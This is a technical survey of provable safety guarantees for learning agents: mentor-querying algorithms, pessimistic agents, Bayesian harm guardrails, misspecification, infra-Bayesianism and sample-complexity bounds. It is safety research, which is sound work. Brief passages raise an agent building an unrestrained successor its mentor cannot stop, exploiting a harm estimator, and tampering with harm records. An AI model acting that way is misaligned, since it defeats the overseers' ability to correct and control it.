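For states with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In the easiest case, with one dimension, a VC dimension of 1, evenly spread states and all constant factors equal to 1, the robot makes about 34,000 queries and 360 mistakes over a million steps. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most 0.36. Over 10¹² steps, this bound falls to about 0.02.

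To extend the result from survival to reward, the proof applies local generalisation to the probabilities of the next state, so each mistake only slightly changes where the robot is likely to end up. Even if its path departs permanently from the mentor's, the robot loses at most one point per step. The regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound on the total added risk. Since that bound goes to zero as T grows, the average regret per step does too.

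Both the rate of queries and the average regret shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the state | Value after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The exponent comes from the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance for a robot that represents camera images with hundreds of numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that demonstrations collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of queries. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because building the list of policies takes so much computation. The 2024 paper's bound on the list's length is about 10⁷⁶ policies for a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps.

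### What local generalisation demands of a neural network

The robot needs to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones, using a distance for which local generalisation holds, but it does not need to know the constant c or how to describe a state in the right terms. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a spot 3 mm wide and the other a spot 3.1 mm wide. Usually the risk of cancer is about the same for both. If the risk rises sharply above 3 mm, a suitable distance has to place the two images far apart, even though they are almost identical.

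A neural network can measure the distance between two states by comparing its internal representations of them, but it isn't specifically trained to separate states that call for different actions. In CoinRun, for example, some detectors missed the moved coin. Overestimating the distance only leads to an unnecessary query, but underestimating it can let the robot act alone where it should have asked. If two states are 0.5 apart but the network puts them within the threshold of 0.001, the limit on the harm from a mistake is 500 times higher than in the proof.

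Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. But they prove that without any local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for smooth states and a policy class with a finite VC dimension.

### Pessimistic agents

An agent can also become cautious by expecting the worst of anything new. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that judges its plans by the most pessimistic of several plausible models of the world and sometimes defers to a mentor. They proved that it eventually does about as well as the mentor, but not how quickly.

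*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler design with a rate of convergence. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward, averaged over time, falls to −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

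The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, to learn strategies it would not have tried. These periods become rarer but longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the theorem's schedule, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% of the time after 10¹² steps.

The capability theorem compares the agent's expected future reward with the best mentor's. Over the first T steps, the number of times the agent falls short by more than a fixed margin grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The comparison starts from the agent's own history at each step, so it doesn't count damage the agent has already done, and protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

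That theorem concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E, the agent never triggers E on its own initiative before a mentor has done so. The reason is that the prior includes an environment that behaves normally until E first happens and then gives −L for ever. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this out while E has not occurred. If E is simple, this environment has enough weight in the prior to make any action that triggers E look terrible.

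The developers do not have to list the events, since the theorem covers all sufficiently simple ones. However, each extra bit of description doubles the required L. An event with a 100-bit description needs an L above 10³⁰, even if C is zero. The capability theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one term in that limit is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the sum cannot exceed T, so the limit is vacuous until T exceeds 216(L + 1)⁶. That is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps for L = 999 and more than 10¹⁸⁰ for an L of 10³⁰. A real agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the two theorems do not currently give useful guarantees of both safety and performance.

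The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, because its prior covers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, and say that experiments must show whether its balance between caution and performance suits real tasks. They acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to do anything that takes more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

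### Mentors who make mistakes

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. In the work on asking for help, the mentor can be imperfect, but the agent's safety is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's. If a mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, they have about a 37% chance of avoiding one over a million steps, and an agent with the same chance has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that lack one.

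Their mentor also has to follow a fixed policy from the known class. A supervisor whose answers in a given state change when they are tired does not meet this condition. Dangerous errors by the mentor are an even bigger problem for Kosoy's theorem, because her agent treats whatever the mentor does as safe. A single unsafe demonstration can teach it to fall into a trap.

The pessimistic agent can withstand some mentor errors. Suppose L is about a million times larger than the minimum for an event E. If a mentor triggers E by mistake, the agent still will not trigger E on its own until E has happened about 6,500 times. With several mentors, the protection depends on the least careful one, because the theorem allows the agent to copy an event that any of them has triggered.

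A competent mentor may also make mistakes when taking over a plan they don't understand. In an online discussion of delegative reinforcement learning, a critic gave the example of an AI system that starts building a nuclear reactor, then asks for help from someone who knows nothing about reactors. A defender suggested that the mentor and agent both keep a diary of their reasoning. The mentor would not build a reactor without reading an explanation first, so the agent would learn to write one. This idea for a theorem has not been proved. Ebtekar and Cohen also say that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit the consequences of another policy's actions.

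### Slow harms and misleading familiarity

Some harms have no single moment at which the agent should ask for help. Suppose a heavy robot widens a crack in the warehouse floor each time it crosses a certain aisle, and the floor collapses after 10,000 crossings. The 2025 theorem can handle this if the robot and the mentor can see the crack. The mentor stops using the aisle when the crack gets too wide, the agent learns to do the same, and a collapse would count fully towards its regret. If the crack is hidden, the mentor would probably keep crossing too, and the theorem no longer applies because it assumes that the agent observes the complete state.

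Discounting can also hide a slow harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. The safety theorem for the pessimistic agent does not depend on this discounting. A short program can recognise the robot's 10,000th crossing, so with a large enough L the agent will not make that crossing before a mentor does. But if the floor is beyond repair after 5,000 crossings, avoiding the 10,000th does not prevent the damage.

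A new situation that looks familiar is harder for every method. Suppose a freshly washed patch of floor looks almost the same as a dry one to the robot's cameras. The algorithm from 2025 finds a close match in its memory and does not ask for help. Its random queries do not prevent an accident either, because the robot takes its proposed action even when it makes a query.

The pessimistic agent tests for novelty differently and may notice a subtle sign. If wet floors produce a faint reflection that the robot has never seen before, a short program can recognise its first appearance. But almost every moment is new in some way, such as the exact position of the boxes. A larger L makes the agent sensitive to more complicated differences, so it also defers to its mentors over harmless ones. No value of L lets the agent detect a wet floor that gives the cameras exactly the same image as a dry one.

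### Avoiding traps by reasoning

People sometimes avoid disasters that neither they nor a mentor has seen before. The critic of delegative reinforcement learning argued that they do this by thinking as well as by learning. For example, governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, using scientific knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. People can also test theories of deterrence without starting nuclear wars. The critic concluded that designers should give an agent a good prior and let it act on its best judgement, rather than require it to approach the best possible performance in a broad class of environments.

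The defender replied that "learning" here only means that the environment is unknown at the start. Learning in this sense includes reasoning, so an agent that already has strong evidence against an action does not need to try it. But the robot cannot work out by reasoning which of two identical doors is safe. If people can foresee traps, some feature of the world must make this possible, and the defender wanted to state that feature as a precise assumption. One suggestion was that the world can be explored in layers, each safe for someone who has studied the earlier ones.

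The defender also suspected that humanity has survived partly because a small group cannot easily destroy everything, and pointed out that people acted on chlorofluorocarbons only after some damage was visible. The critic answered that most species have gone extinct, and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought. He also worried about posterior sampling, a common learning method that draws one hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it. An agent that gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial might have a 5% chance of starting one in each round of learning.

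The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An agent can recognise a trap in advance by reasoning only if it starts from true assumptions, such as that the laws of physics are the same behind both doors. Such assumptions are a good reason to expect a well-informed agent to do better than the worst case in the proof. To turn that expectation into a certificate, developers would have to state the assumptions and show that they hold where the agent will work.

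## When the true environment is outside the hypothesis class

An agent needs true assumptions to avoid a trap by reasoning. Much of the theory of learning agents also relies on an assumption, called realisability, that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. For a Bayesian learner, the true environment must also have a prior probability above zero. When realisability fails, the learner's hypotheses are misspecified.

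In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) argues that realistic agents cannot rely on realisability. An agent can plan only with hypotheses it has enough compute to simulate, and the world is far more complicated than any of these. The world may also contain other agents, and if Alice's exact model of Bob includes Bob's exact model of Alice, the simulation never ends.

### A failure rate that changes

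Suppose the warehouse robot considers just two possible failure rates, 1% and 20%, and initially finds them equally likely. In its first 500 tasks it fails 5 times. The log odds in favour of 1%, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are then

495 · ln(0.99/0.80) − 5 · ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ 105.5 − 15.0 ≈ 90.

The robot now gives the 20% rate a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. A contractor then resurfaces the floor, and the true failure rate jumps to 50%. The log odds of 1% against 20% fall by about 1.4 per task on average, so it takes about 65 more tasks, including about 33 failures, before the robot considers 20% more likely than 1%. After that it becomes increasingly certain of 20%, and its estimate never rises above 20%.

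This can lead to large losses. Suppose a success is worth 1 unit of reward, a failure −3 and parking 0. Working is then better than parking as long as the failure rate is below 25%. The robot therefore never parks, although it now loses an average of one unit per task.

Adding 50% to the list of hypotheses helps only after a long delay. Under all three hypotheses the rate never changes, so the robot judges them on its whole record, including the 500 early tasks. It would prefer 20% until about 1,020 tasks after the change. A hypothesis that allows for change works much better, but somebody has to think of that kind of change beforehand. If the robot assumes a one in 1,000 chance at each task of a jump from 1% to 50%, it needs only about five tasks to favour the jump.

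### Which guarantees need realisability

A bound on Bayesian regret limits regret in the true environment only under realisability. Since regret against the best policy is never negative, a true environment with prior probability w contributes at least w times its own regret to the average, so

regret in the true environment ≤ (Bayesian regret) / w.

With a Bayesian regret of 100 and w = 0.001, the limit is 100,000. With w = 0 there is no limit at all.

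Low regret under every hypothesis does not imply good behaviour in environments outside the class. Suppose the robot sees a red or green light before each task, and all its hypotheses treat the lights as independent draws with fixed probabilities. One of its two actions is always better. A policy could take the worse action as long as the lights have alternated perfectly, starting with red, and switch permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis that gives both colours a real chance, the pattern soon breaks, and the policy takes the worse action only about once on average. In a warehouse where the lights always alternate this way, it takes the worse action forever. Nobody would design this policy on purpose, but a regret bound for those hypotheses does not rule it out.

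Neither PAC-Bayes bounds nor the regret bound for Hedge requires realisability. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any distribution of i.i.d. cases, and the Hedge bound holds for any bounded losses. However, these bounds only give reason to expect that a learner will come close to the best candidate available.

A forecast's loss on a task is the squared gap between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). At a true failure rate of 50%, the correct forecast has an average loss of 0.25, a forecast of 20% has 0.34, and a forecast of 1% has 0.49. Over a million tasks at this rate, Hedge with only the 20% and 1% forecasts has an expected loss of at most about 0.341 per task, which is close to the loss of the better forecast but well above 0.25.

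A PAC-Bayes bound computed from fresh tasks at the new rate would also be around 0.34 or higher. The tester would at least see a poor score, but would get no warning from the Bayesian robot's growing confidence in 20%.

Kosoy points out that researchers understand misspecification much better in classification and online prediction than in reinforcement learning. One goal for agents is an "agnostic" regret bound of the form

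Reg(T) ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + c · d · T,

where d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis and c is a constant. With c = 1 and d = 0.01, the second term allows a loss of 10,000 points over a million steps, and more learning does not reduce it. Kosoy cites one existing result of this kind, but notes that an agent that acts optimally given its prior does not seem to satisfy such a bound automatically.

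### A bound on harm in each context

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound the probability of harm separately for each action in each context, instead of on average over a distribution. A guardrail could then reject any action whose bound is too high.

In one analogy, the hypotheses form a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. Trusting the most pessimistic member is safe, but it lets a single implausible theory block everything. The proposed compromise is to look for a hypothesis that is both pessimistic and plausible.

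Let P(h) be the current posterior probability of hypothesis h, and H(h) the probability of harm from the proposed action if h is true. For i.i.d. data, the cautious choice is the hypothesis c that maximises P(h) · H(h). Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts 20%. The products are 0.009 and 0.02, so c is the second hypothesis and the guardrail uses 20%. The posterior-weighted average would be 2.9%.

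With enough data, the harm probability under the true hypothesis h* is at most H(c). The proof takes three steps.

1. If h* has a prior above zero and the hypotheses are all distinct, its posterior eventually exceeds every other, so P(h*) ≥ P(c).
2. By the choice of c, P(c) · H(c) ≥ P(h*) · H(h*).
3. Together these give P(h*) · H(c) ≥ P(h*) · H(h*), and dividing by P(h*) gives H(c) ≥ H(h*).

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so an operator cannot tell from it when the guardrail becomes reliable.

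An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its policy changes as it learns. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that 1/P(h*), where P(h*) is the posterior probability of the true hypothesis, never rises on average as data arrive. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, P(h*) stays at or above δ times its prior value however long the agent runs.

The guardrail can therefore rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of h*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the kept hypotheses is an upper limit on the true harm probability in every context and at every time.

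With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. A hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0001 therefore stays on the list, and if it predicts that every action is deadly, the guardrail blocks them all.

Both theorems assume that the hypothesis class contains the true environment (realisability). After the warehouse floor changes, the cautious choice for i.i.d. data switches to 20% only about two tasks earlier than the ordinary posterior does. It then gives an upper limit of 20% when the actual failure rate is 50%.

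Bengio and colleagues also describe a case in which a misspecified posterior never settles. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner has only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the posterior favours one of these wrong hypotheses by more than 10¹⁷ to one. It later favours the other just as strongly, and it switches between them infinitely often.

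### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an artificial bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has a subset of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. The agent starts by considering all 1,024 possible lists equally likely. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so high reward conflicts with safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

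A guardrail that knew the true list prevented almost all explosions when its risk threshold was low enough, but not when it allowed a 10% risk per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior was also safe at low thresholds. At higher thresholds it often let the bandit explode, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the guardrail that knew the list.

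The results for the non-i.i.d. guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

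Since each list has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives 95% confidence only for α below about 0.00005. The guarantee is therefore strong only at settings where the agent could do very little. The test also satisfied realisability by design, so it does not measure what happens when the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class.

Limiting this overcaution is the first of six open problems in the paper, and the researchers suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Two others are the computational problems of estimating the posterior and finding the cautious hypothesis quickly enough to check each action. Developers also need to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability, and to allow for errors in the neural network that estimates it, which an agent might learn to exploit. The remaining problem concerns realisability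 directly. A complete theory of the world is too large to use, so the researchers hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of what could go wrong.

Another difficulty is that "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. A small α keeps both hypotheses under consideration with high probability. The guardrail can flag tampering before the first attempt, but only if its hypothesis class contains the first hypothesis and that hypothesis counts tampering as harmful.

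### Safety relative to the posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which estimates the average probability of harm over all plausible hypotheses. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the system should give weight to both instead of picking one. This avoids one kind of overconfidence, but the average still includes only the hypotheses the system considers.

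A theorem in the follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, addresses a different danger: that training produces a predictor which systematically hides harm. Their predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, and training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The theorem has the form

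P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among predictors drawn at random from the starting distribution. C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both should be small, but these arguments are not measurements of a real system.

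The theorem defines danger relative to the posterior, not the true environment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and they leave open whether it captures the relevant hazards. Just after the floor changes, a predictor that exactly matched the robot's posterior would be honest in their sense, but it would still predict a failure rate of 1%, which is wrong by a factor of 50.

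### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the realisability assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one. The agent does not assign probabilities within the set. It values each policy by its expected reward under the worst member:

V(C, π) = min V(e, π), over all environments e in the set C.

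For a single set, the agent picks the policy with the highest such value. This resembles a distributionally robust bound, except that the agent can consider several sets and learn from experience which of them fit. Its regret for a set C is the best worst-case value that any policy could achieve, minus its own:

Reg(C, π) = max V(C, π′) − V(C, π), over all policies π′.

If the true environment is in C, the agent's expected reward is at least V(C, π), so the agent earns at least the best reward anyone could guarantee from knowing C alone, minus the regret. Some set still has to contain the true environment, but no hypothesis has to describe that environment completely.

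A hypothesis that is a set of environments can express partial knowledge, such as "every second light is green, and the others could be anything". The policy that goes wrong when the lights alternate has high regret for this hypothesis, because one environment in the set produces that pattern. A low regret bound that covers this hypothesis therefore rules the policy out.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), also by Kosoy, proves regret bounds for repeated choices in which each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every action. In one special case, the regret over N rounds grows like D²√N, ignoring logarithms, where D is the dimension of the problem. With D = 10 and a million rounds, this is about 100,000, or 0.1 per round, if the constant factor is 1. The paper leaves open when an algorithm can achieve low regret efficiently, and how to extend the results to agents whose actions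 change the state of the environment.

### The price of worst-case planning

If the robot assumes only that the failure rate can be anywhere from 1% to 50% and can change at any time, then in the worst case it loses one unit per task by working. It therefore parks immediately and gives up about 480 units it could have earned in the first 500 tasks. If the range stops at 20%, the robot keeps working, but its guarantee no longer holds once the rate reaches 50%. An agent that considers both ranges can work at first and park when its earnings fall below what the narrower range guarantees.

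In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in what they describe as the first working implementation. The agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay 1 unit with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better machine can also lose the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two kinds of world, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability for each. The table gives results for agents that always choose the machine with the higher estimated value.

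| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Those figures are consistent with 100 choices per run and 0.4 units of regret for each wrong choice, so the agent avoided the better machine almost every time.

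The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both kinds of world, so this experiment tests a bad prior rather than an environment outside the class. Aryal and colleagues also say their method covers only small problems without changing states, and their regret bounds still grow linearly with time.

Worst-case guarantees have another weakness when the environment turns out better than expected. In an online discussion, a critic described an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If enough unexpected good things happen, the agent can touch the stove and still earn more than its guaranteed minimum, so the regret bound does not forbid it. A defender agreed that the bound alone permits this, but said that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, and that an agent has to explore such hypotheses to learn.

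### Traps and misspecification together

Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of the two doors. If the two possible environments are separate hypotheses, the earlier proof still applies, because a single environment is a set with one member. If they form one set, the best guarantee is half the maximum reward, which the robot gets by flipping a coin. Its regret is then zero, even though it falls down the stairs half the time.

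AISI lists as an open question whether an algorithm can keep its regret growing more slowly than time when the environment contains traps and may also lie outside the hypothesis class. Such a regret bound would address the worry that one catastrophic action or a small error in the model can void a safety guarantee.

A mentor helps with traps, but the existing theorems about mentors also make realisability assumptions. Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses has to include the true environment, and Plaut and colleagues' policy class has to include the mentor's policy. A misspecified agent may also be wrongly certain that it doesn't need to ask the mentor. When the warehouse floor changes, for example, the robot's odds in favour of the old failure rate are about 10³⁹ to one.

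AISI suggests password-guessing games as the standard test. In Kosoy's version, an agent types digits into a terminal, earns a reward for the correct password and starts again after a wrong one. A 40-bit password has a short description, but finding it takes about 550 billion attempts on average. A simple environment can therefore be extremely slow to learn, even without traps.

If the terminal locks permanently after three wrong attempts, the game contains a trap. If the agent considers only 30-bit passwords, its hypothesis class is also misspecified. The best policy for the true environment enters the right password on the first attempt, so an algorithm for this game would need either extra information, such as a mentor's help, or a weaker comparator.

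## Do bounds from simple environments predict large systems?

A password game is small enough for researchers to analyse exactly. A developer who wants a regret bound for a warehouse robot or a language model needs to know how such results change as the environment grows.

### Tabular bounds at scale

A tabular learner keeps a separate record for every combination of a state and an action, and nothing it learns about one combination applies to any other. Suppose there are S states and A actions, episodes last H steps, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. After T steps in total, the best possible worst-case regret grows like

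√(HSAT),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Some algorithm stays within this limit in every environment of that size, and no algorithm can do much better in all of them.

The average regret per step is therefore about √(HSA/T). With H = 200, S = 100 million and A = 18, the average falls below 0.01 only after about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ steps. A simulator running a million steps per second would take about 114 years to complete them. If the hidden constant in the regret bound were 10 instead of 1, the simulator would take 100 times as long.

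Many practical environments are much larger. For the 50-shelf warehouse, which has 10¹⁵ states, the formula gives about 4 × 10²² steps with the same H and A. Each extra shelf doubles the number of steps.

*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reviews tabular bounds that depend only logarithmically on the horizon, and others that remove the horizon but depend more heavily on the numbers of states and actions. The second kind is poorly suited to large environments, where the number of states is the main problem.

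### Replacing the number of states

A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to others, so a robot that has learned to avoid one wet patch of floor may avoid others too. Theories of function approximation are meant to capture this by replacing the number of states in a bound with a measure of structure.

In the simplest version, d known numbers describe each combination of state and action. The rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of those numbers. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, compare the resulting rates. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best policy is roughly

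HSA/ε² for a table, and

H²d²/ε² for a linear environment.

With ε = 0.01, the tabular case again needs 3.6 × 10¹⁵ steps. A linear environment with d = 100 needs 4 × 10¹² steps, regardless of how many states it has.

More general theories use measures such as the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which no answer can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones. An answer is unpredictable in this sense if the learner's class contains two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but clearly disagree on the new one. For linear functions of d numbers, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

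The eluder dimension can be far larger for neural networks. A ReLU unit, a standard building block of these networks, outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. In 24 dimensions, there are 196,560 directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. For each of these directions, there is a ReLU unit that gives a nonzero output for that direction and zero for all the others. A learner that has checked 100,000 of them and seen only zeros therefore still cannot predict the output for the next one. This means the eluder dimension of a single unit with 24 inputs is at least 196,560, compared with about 24 for a linear function.

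Researchers can rarely compute such a measure for a deep network, because this requires searching over all lists of inputs and all pairs of networks. Some other measures depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which developers usually don't know. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, even the broadest theories of strategic exploration apply only to environments with substantial linear or low-rank structure. "Low-rank" means that a small number of hidden factors determine what happens next.

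### Testing the bounds on 155 environments

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether such theory predicts practice. An earlier comparison by other researchers used tabular algorithms in artificial environments with fewer than 1,000 states. Laidlaw and colleagues instead built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game collection Procgen and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. A program visited every state of each environment and recorded the results of every action. Some of the resulting tables have over 100 million states.

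All the environments are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. They have 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. The researchers cut some games short to keep the tables manageable.

They ran two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms for five million steps in each environment. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy directly, while DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the value of each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. For each environment that an algorithm solved, the researchers compared the number of steps it had needed with five theoretical bounds:

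- The worst-case bound, about HA^H/2, allows for trying about half of all possible action sequences.
- The optimism-based bound, HSA, covers an algorithm that assumes the best about any action it has not tried enough.
- The covering-length bound is HL, where L is the number of episodes of random actions needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state.
- The planning-window bound is H²A^W, where W is how many steps ahead an agent has to look to choose well if it ignores all later rewards.
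- The effective-horizon bound is H²A^h, where h is a new measure that the paper introduces.

In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean the bound put the environments in the right order of difficulty. The median factor shows how far the bound typically was from the actual number of steps, in either direction.

| Bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Median factor, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median factor, DQN |
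|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Optimism-based | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 0.27 | 3.9 × 10⁶ |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 0.58 | 8.0 × 10⁴ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |

The optimism-based bound was closest in size but ranked the environments poorly. The effective horizon ranked them best, and it predicted how many samples PPO needed slightly better than DQN's results did (a correlation of 0.77).

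The researchers also used each bound to predict whether an algorithm would solve each environment. With the best cut-off chosen afterwards, predictions from the effective horizon were correct for PPO in 86% of cases. Predictions from the worst-case bound were correct in 63%, barely better than always predicting success (61%). For DQN, the effective horizon had almost no advantage, with 86% of predictions correct compared with 85% for the covering length and planning window.

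The experiment tests the five bounds as predictors rather than as certificates, because each theorem concerns an algorithm other than PPO or DQN. None of them is a proved limit on either algorithm, so PPO can need more steps than a bound in the table allows.

### How the effective horizon works

An unexpected pattern led Laidlaw and colleagues to the new measure. They calculated the value of each action under a policy that always acts at random, which is the expected total reward from taking that action once and then acting at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, always picking the action with the highest value was optimal. PPO solved 77% of those environments, but only 29% of the other 51.

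The pattern fails when a good outcome depends on acting carefully later. Suppose the shortest route through the warehouse runs along a ledge. A robot that moves at random would probably fall off, so the random policy's values are higher for a long detour, even though a careful robot could take the ledge safely.

To handle harder cases, the researchers designed a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It builds up a plan one action at a time:

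1. From the state that the plan has reached so far, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Add the first action of the best sequence to the plan, then repeat from the next state.

This takes about H²A^k · m steps. Writing m as a power of A turns the total into H²A^h, with

h = k + log_A(m).

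The effective horizon is the smallest h that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, suppose there are four actions and 100 steps, and GORP succeeds with k = 1 and m = 16. Then h is 3, and GORP needs 640,000 steps, while the worst-case bound is about 8 × 10⁶¹.

The required number of random trials, m, depends mainly on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell the two actions apart.

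Two artificial environments show why the effective horizon does better than the other measures. In the first, only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, so random trials almost never find it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. In the second, every correct action earns a point, so a few trials are enough, and the effective horizon barely grows with the length of the episode. The optimism-based and covering-length bounds are enormous even there, because they allow for visiting every state, of which there can be about A^H.

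If all the points arrive at the end of the episode instead, the planning window becomes as long as the episode. The effective horizon does not change, because random trials run to the end and still collect the points.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ for the worst case. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the formula's figure is still over 100 times too high.

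### Changes in reward, and longer games

A useful theory should also predict which changes to training will help. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with extra rewards for progress. The effective horizon's predictions of the resulting change in the number of steps had a correlation of 0.48 with the results for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The other three bounds ignore rewards, so they predict no change.

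The effective horizon's predictions gave some indication of which changes would help most, but were far off on how much they would help. The predicted change was typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change was typically off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. The paper describes the predictions as accurate, which is a stronger claim than its figures support.

The researchers also started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 environments, and report that the effective horizon predicted the effect of pre-training well. The covering length is the only other bound that depends on the starting policy, and its predictions were far off.

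Nobody can build a complete table for a full-length Atari game, so the researchers compared the algorithms directly on seven such games. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. These results suggest a similar explanation may hold for longer episodes, but they do not test the bound itself.

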